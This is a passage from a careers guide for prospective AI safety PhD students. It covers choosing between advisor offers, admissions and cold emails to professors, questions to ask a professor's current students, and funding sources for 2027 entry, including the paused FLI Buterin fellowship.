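The organisation made this argument while treating transformative AI as plausible by the end of the 2030s. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, a good fit has much less time to help. The point about leaving still holds, and fit also matters in the first year, since a student who gets on badly with an advisor is unlikely to do much good research that year.

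### A worked comparison

Suppose an applicant has two offers. One is from an excellent mentor who works outside AI safety but lets students spend a day a week on it. The other is from an average mentor who does safety research and would have the student work on it full-time.

These figures are invented to show which assumptions the choice depends on. A year of full-time safety research by a PhD student counts as one unit. After a five-year PhD, both students work on safety full-time, and the excellent mentor's student produces three units a year while the average mentor's student produces two. Research done after transformative AI arrives counts as zero.

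If AI arrives exactly ten years after the start, the excellent mentor's student produces one unit during the PhD and 15 afterwards, or 16 in total. The average mentor's student produces five and then ten, or 15 in total. The table gives the totals under other assumptions.

| Offer | AI arrives after exactly 10 years | Equally likely at any time within 10 years | AI arrives after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
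| Average mentor, safety full-time | 15 | 6.3 | 2 |
| Excellent mentor, safety one day a week | 16 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Excellent mentor, safety half the time | 17.5 | 5.6 | 1 |
| Excellent mentor, safety full-time | 20 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Excellent mentor, one day a week, and half the later work is on problems that don't matter | 8.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The choice depends heavily on how much safety work the excellent mentor allows. If AI could arrive at any time within ten years, the excellent mentor's student needs to spend two-thirds of the PhD on safety to match the average mentor's student. If the student spends one day a week on safety, the better training would have to raise their later output to 4.4 units a year, more than twice that of the average mentor's student.

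Poor judgement about which problems matter can do even more harm. If half of the later work is on the wrong problems, the excellent mentor is the worse choice in every column, including the one with a full ten years. An applicant who accepts the excellent mentor's offer should therefore arrange regular contact with safety researchers from the beginning. The average mentor's student could also misjudge problems, since doing safety research doesn't guarantee choosing the right problems within it.

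The table probably overstates the value of the excellent mentor in the full-time row. It assumes that the mentoring stays excellent when the student works on a topic that doesn't interest the advisor, and Rogers-Smith's advice about feedback gives reason to doubt that. But it also leaves out what the student could learn from other people in a strong department, and the chance that the student will want to change topic.

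An excellent mentor who is keen on safety would usually be better than either offer, and Gleave already thought in 2020 that such advisors were becoming easier to find. If none is available, a student may be able to have the excellent mentor as main advisor and the safety researcher as a second advisor or committee member. Before relying on a professor's promise of freedom, the applicant can ask the professor's current students how much of their week they spend on projects they chose themselves, and whether those projects get as much of the professor's attention as the rest.

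## Contacting professors, applying and finding funding

In the United States, a committee usually decides PhD admissions, and applicants name the professors they hope to work with in a statement of purpose. In Britain, according to Gleave's 2020 guide, applicants normally contact a professor first and agree a topic, then submit a research proposal of two or three pages. A professor who doesn't answer emails is therefore a bigger problem in Britain, because the applicant has nobody to agree the topic with. Applicants to American universities can still name that professor in their statement. Some departments have different procedures, so it helps to read each one's admissions page.

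British PhDs are also shorter, with a minimum of three years, whereas American ones often take up to six, so a student who starts in Britain with the wrong topic has less time to change it. Lewis Hammond, who was about halfway through his PhD at Oxford, told AI Safety Support's 2021 panel that it was far too short and very hard to extend.

### Getting past the committee

In American computer science departments, graduate students typically screen applications first. Shortlisted applications then go to professors whom the applicant has named or who work on related topics, so naming someone who is on leave may waste a chance to influence who reads the application.

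The first reviewers read applications quickly. One of Gleave's colleagues at Berkeley read 120 applications in a year, each 20 to 30 pages long, at about eight minutes apiece, and suspected that most reviewers spent less time. Reviewers often start with the CV or the reference letters, so Gleave recommends mentioning anything important, such as a publication, in the CV, the statement and the letters.

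Reviewers mostly look for evidence that the applicant can do research. 80,000 Hours estimates that an applicant probably needs something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference to get into a top-20 machine learning programme. Workshops are smaller meetings, often attached to conferences, and usually accept papers more readily. The estimate is undated but seems to be from about 2023. In 2020, Gleave thought applicants were extremely unlikely to get into a top-five programme without at least one publication. Both are informed guesses, not admissions statistics, and the field has grown since, so the standard may now be higher. Applicants can ask recent entrants to a programme what they had published when they applied.

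Applicants who fall short have a few options. Rachel Freedman told the panel that a referee can mention a paper still under review. Stephen Casper suggested writing a survey paper, which needs no computing budget, or a blog post that shows real understanding of a piece of research. Some people work as research assistants for a year or two first. Freedman thought waiting a year was probably worthwhile only if the applicant spent it on research.

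Some programs reject even strong applicants. Gleave got into Berkeley, the University of Washington, Oxford and Cambridge, but Carnegie Mellon rejected him. Freedman got into Berkeley, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, but MIT rejected her. An applicant who wants to work with one particular professor should also apply elsewhere.

### The first email

Some professors don't want to hear from applicants who haven't been admitted yet, and they often say so on their websites. The best way to approach other professors is through an introduction from someone they know. An applicant without an introduction has to show in a few lines that they understand the professor's work.

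Gleave and 80,000 Hours both give advice on cold emails, mainly for students looking for research experience, but most of it applies to PhD enquiries too. Professors receive a lot of generic messages, and one that could have gone to anybody gives them little reason to pick out its sender. 80,000 Hours suggests reading some of the professor's papers and mentioning relevant courses, code or attempts to replicate published results. Freedman recommended presenting one's interests as an extension of the professor's recent work. AI tools can now produce a fluent summary of anyone's papers, so a small result of the applicant's own is more convincing than a summary. An email might read:

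> I am applying to start a PhD in your department in autumn 2027. I reran the main experiment from your paper on detecting false answers from language models, and found that the detector misses most of them after I retrain the model on medical text (code linked below). I would like to find out why, because people may come to rely on detectors like this to supervise much more capable systems. Are you taking students for 2027, and would you consider supervising a thesis on this?

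The professor can answer both questions in one line. Asking about a specific thesis tells an applicant more than asking whether the professor is interested in AI safety, since almost anyone can say yes to that. An applicant to a British university could also ask whether the professor would comment on a draft proposal.

Professors on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) roster applied to join it, so applicants can mention their profiles and raise catastrophic risk directly. Professors who appear only in the 80,000 Hours supervisor table may not know about the table, so applicants do better to start with their papers.

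PhD students and postdocs are often more responsive than professors. They are the right people to ask how a method works, whether the group has room, or what the professor thinks of safety research. Hammond pointed out that postdocs and other senior members may do most of the supervision when a professor is very busy, which is another reason for applicants to get to know them. But a professor still has to agree to take the applicant on.

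### How often professors reply

Two experiments give some idea of what to expect. For *What Happens Before?* (2015), Milkman, Akinola and Chugh emailed 6,548 professors at 259 American universities in 2010, posing as prospective PhD students. Each email expressed interest in the professor's research and asked for ten minutes to discuss it, either that day or the following Monday. The researchers randomly varied the student's name to suggest a particular gender and ethnicity, and kept the wording otherwise identical.

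Professors replied to 67% of the emails within a week, and 95% of those replies came within 48 hours. This is a high rate for a message that didn't mention any papers, which suggests that generic emails can get replies. However, the students asked only for a short meeting on a day when they would already be on campus, and a professor may agree to that without being interested in supervising them.

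White men received more replies than other students. In engineering and computer science, when the proposed meeting was a week away, the reply rate for women and ethnic minority students combined was about 11 percentage points lower than for white men. The estimated gap was 13.5 points for Black women and 4.6 points for white women, though the gap for white women could be due to chance. Milkman and colleagues found no further bias among professors who did reply. Applicants from these groups therefore have extra reason not to take silence as a judgment of their work, and may benefit more from an introduction.

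The second experiment used a more specific email and got fewer replies. Smirnova, Shannon and Teplitskiy describe it in *The effect of trainee career intentions on mentor's interest in the trainee* (2025). In December 2022, they emailed 2,442 immunology and microbiology researchers in the United States as an invented student with an excellent academic record, two years of research experience and an interest in the recipient's work. Of the 2,202 emails that didn't bounce, recipients opened 1,398 and answered 805, which is 58% of those opened and 37% of those delivered. In a sample of 162 replies, slightly more than half of the researchers agreed to talk, and many of those who refused said they weren't recruiting. Overall, about one in five delivered emails led to an offer of a conversation.

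At that rate, an applicant who wrote to ten professors would get two conversations on average and would have about a one-in-nine chance of getting none. Machine learning professors may be harder to reach because their field has attracted so many applicants. Most replies in the 2010 study came within two days, so it makes sense to send one reminder after a week and then move on.

Smirnova and colleagues also varied whether the student's email mentioned a future in industry, a future in academia, or neither, but this made no robust difference to the reply rate. This is weak evidence about computer science, but it suggests that a student who hopes to join a company's safety team doesn't need to hide it.

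### Writing about safety in a statement

A professor who has agreed to talk about safety may be only one of several people who read the application. Gleave advises spending two or three sentences on why the proposed problems matter to society and how this motivates the applicant. A longer explanation could put readers off by implying that their own field isn't a priority.

The rest of the statement should show technical ability. Gleave suggests discussing topics such as adversarial examples or safe exploration (how a system can learn by trial and error without doing damage), citing earlier work, and relating the research to problems in existing systems. He advises leaving out moral philosophy unless the programme is interdisciplinary. He also suggests writing a statement that would appeal to both Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who is dismissive of concerns about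 AI catastrophe.

Applicants also have to decide how specific to make their statement of purpose. An American statement is not a research proposal, and one that focuses on a single idea may lose readers who don't care about it. Gleave recommends starting with a broad area and then giving a few particular questions, unless applicants know their readers will like the single idea. He also thinks a marginal applicant might gain from being more specific, because it will put off some reviewers but could win over others.

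This advice dates from 2020, when fewer academics had thought about catastrophic risks from AI. Reviewers are now more likely to know the arguments, but they still disagree about them, so it still makes sense to be brief.

Casper told the panel that applicants can often present safety topics as near-term problems, and should be able to discuss self-driving cars or biased models as well as they discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI). This framing works well with a committee, but a future advisor may still object to the topic itself, so applicants should tell the advisor their real motive before accepting a place.

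An application to a safety funder needs to say more about catastrophic risk than a statement written for a computer science committee. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), for example, offers *Career development and transition funding*, which favours people who have thought deeply about global catastrophic risk and can explain how their plans might reduce it. For a project on detecting false answers, the statement for the committee could begin with people misled by today's chatbots, and the funding application with a future AI system that deceives its overseers.

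### What to ask the professor's students

Applicants can check a professor's promises with current and former students. In Britain, they should do this before submitting a proposal. In the United States, they can wait until they have an offer, when there are fewer groups to investigate, but should ask before accepting it. Pablo Moreno, another panellist, recommended asking students how happy they are and how much freedom they have. It is harder to give a polite but empty answer to a more specific question. The warning signs below are rules of thumb.

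| Question | Answer that should rule the advisor out |
|---|---|
| How often do you meet your advisor alone, and who else comments on your work? | Less than once a month, and nobody else fills the gap |
| Who chose your current project, and could you have refused it? | The advisor's grants determine every project until the end of the PhD |
| Has anyone here worked on safety, and how did the advisor react? | The advisor agreed at first, then treated it as a distraction from the thesis |
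| What happens to your pay if you change topic? | Students have lost their funding for doing so |
| Has anyone left the group early, and could I speak to them? | Several people have left, and students are afraid to discuss it |
| Would you choose this advisor again? | More than one student says no |

One unhappy student may have had an unusual experience, so it is best to ask at least two or three people, including someone who has left. Former students can often speak more freely, although some still depend on the advisor for references.

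Other answers are disappointing but don't rule a professor out. If nobody in the group has worked on safety, the professor may never have had a student who wanted to. The applicant can ask what the professor would do if a safety project took six months and produced no paper. A weekly meeting with a good postdoc can make up for a professor who is often away, provided the postdoc isn't about to leave.

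Ruling out an advisor usually ends a British application, but an American department with other suitable professors may still be a good choice. The department's resources are also worth asking about. Freedman said her department at Berkeley didn't have enough desks for a while and had no usable Wi-Fi for most of one semester. A student who plans to experiment on large models should ask who pays for computing.

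### The Buterin fellowship and its pause

For several years, the FLI roster was also where applicants for the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship could find a mentor. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the fellowship covers five years of tuition and fees, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 fund for research expenses. FLI also refunded shortlisted applicants' fees for up to five PhD applications. FLI is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and has given no date for resuming. It has also paused its PhD fellowship in US-China AI governance.

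To accept the award, fellows had to confirm they knew that FLI considers it a net negative for humanity when a fellow joins a company that is racing to build AGI or superintelligence without pushing for strong binding regulation, even if they join its safety team. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. Fellows also agreed that if they took a job at such a company within two years of finishing the fellowship, they would donate half of their gross pay every month, including half of any bonuses or stock options, to a charity acceptable to both them and FLI.

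FLI says it wants a research community free of financial conflicts of interest. The condition could be expensive for fellows. Someone earning $300,000 would give away $150,000 a year, with no stated end date. The condition also covers some of the main employers of safety researchers. If the fellowship returns with the same condition, applicants who hope to join one of these companies should ask before accepting how long the donations would last.

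The pause in FLI's fellowship programme makes little difference to most applicants' chances of funding, because the programme was small. FLI lists 15 fellows, eight from the class of 2022 and only two each from 2024 and 2025. Six of the 15 were at Berkeley.

The roster has lost more of its usefulness, since professors who joined mainly in the hope of getting a student they wouldn't have to pay for now have less reason to answer. Professors who join during the pause probably have less of a financial motive, so their membership is slightly better evidence of interest in safety. The profiles are as useful as before for finding out what each professor works on.

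### Funding for 2027

Many American PhD programmes pay their students through teaching or research posts, so outside funding is often optional there. In Britain, a university can offer a place without funding. The table lists the status of several sources of AI safety funding as of 5 December 2026.

| Funding | What it covers | Status for 2027 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving career development funding | Graduate study, with the amount based on the applicant's budget | Rolling applications, with no closing date as of July 2026 |
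| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, plus $600 for wellbeing and productivity | Open until 20 December 2026 |
| Oxford AIMS studentship in AI governance | Full funding for four years | Advertised for October 2027; confirm the deadline |
| Oxford Technical AI Governance studentships | Doctoral study in engineering or computer science | Main deadline has probably passed; ask about remaining awards |
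| Buterin PhD Fellowship | Tuition, fees, stipend and research expenses | Paused |

Of the four schemes still running, only Coefficient Giving's could pay a student's living costs at a university other than Oxford. It is open to people in any country, and its examples of suitable applicants include a final-year undergraduate who wants to do a PhD in machine learning to help reduce risks from AI. People can apply before they know which universities will admit them. The short application consists of a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a rough budget, a CV and a transcript. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks, so someone who applied now could hear in January, before many American departments make their offers.

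The scheme is for people who can't get enough money elsewhere, but Coefficient Giving also considers applicants whose existing funding restricts their research or requires them to teach. A student with a funded American offer could argue that they qualify if their pay depends on working on an advisor's unrelated grant.

The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems with different goals can cooperate. In the round that closed in October 2024, it offered up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, plus tuition. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers neither, but suits a student who has a salary and needs computing time. People starting a PhD in 2027 can apply. They need a two-page proposal on a problem involving several agents, since the foundation generally doesn't consider work on aligning a single AI system with a single person. Competition may still be strong, as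 the foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for the previous round, which produced 14 fellows.

Oxford's awards are useful for applicants interested in governance, whom the two main lists of advisors serve poorly. *Industry studentships*, from Oxford's doctoral training centre for autonomous machines (AIMS CDT), advertises a four-year place under Maike Osborne and Robert Trager. Applicants must quote the place's reference number and tell the centre's administrator that they have applied, which is a good time to confirm the deadline.

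Applicants for the Technical AI Governance studentships apply directly to Oxford's engineering or computer science department. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *How to Apply?* gave a deadline of 2 December 2025 for the previous round but allowed later applications if awards remained. This year, the Oxford Department of Engineering Science's *Research Studentships* gives a deadline of 2 December 2026 for the department's funded places. Anyone who missed it can ask the initiative whether it will again consider late applications.

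### Why bringing money helps

80,000 Hours suggests that students apply for safety funding and, if they get it, tell the researchers they contact. A professor normally has to fund a new student for several years, often from a grant that commits the group to particular work. If the student already has a stipend, a professor with no spare money can take them on, and the student is freer to choose a safety topic. The stipend also makes it easier to change advisors. Alex Turner had to give up his pay when he changed his.

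An American admissions committee can still reject an applicant who has funding, and a professor with ten students may have no time for an eleventh. The size and length of the award also matter. A $7,000 computing budget won't persuade a professor who needs to cover a salary, and a one-year award leaves most of the PhD unfunded. An applicant should therefore tell the professor what the money covers and when it ends, and ask who would pay after that.
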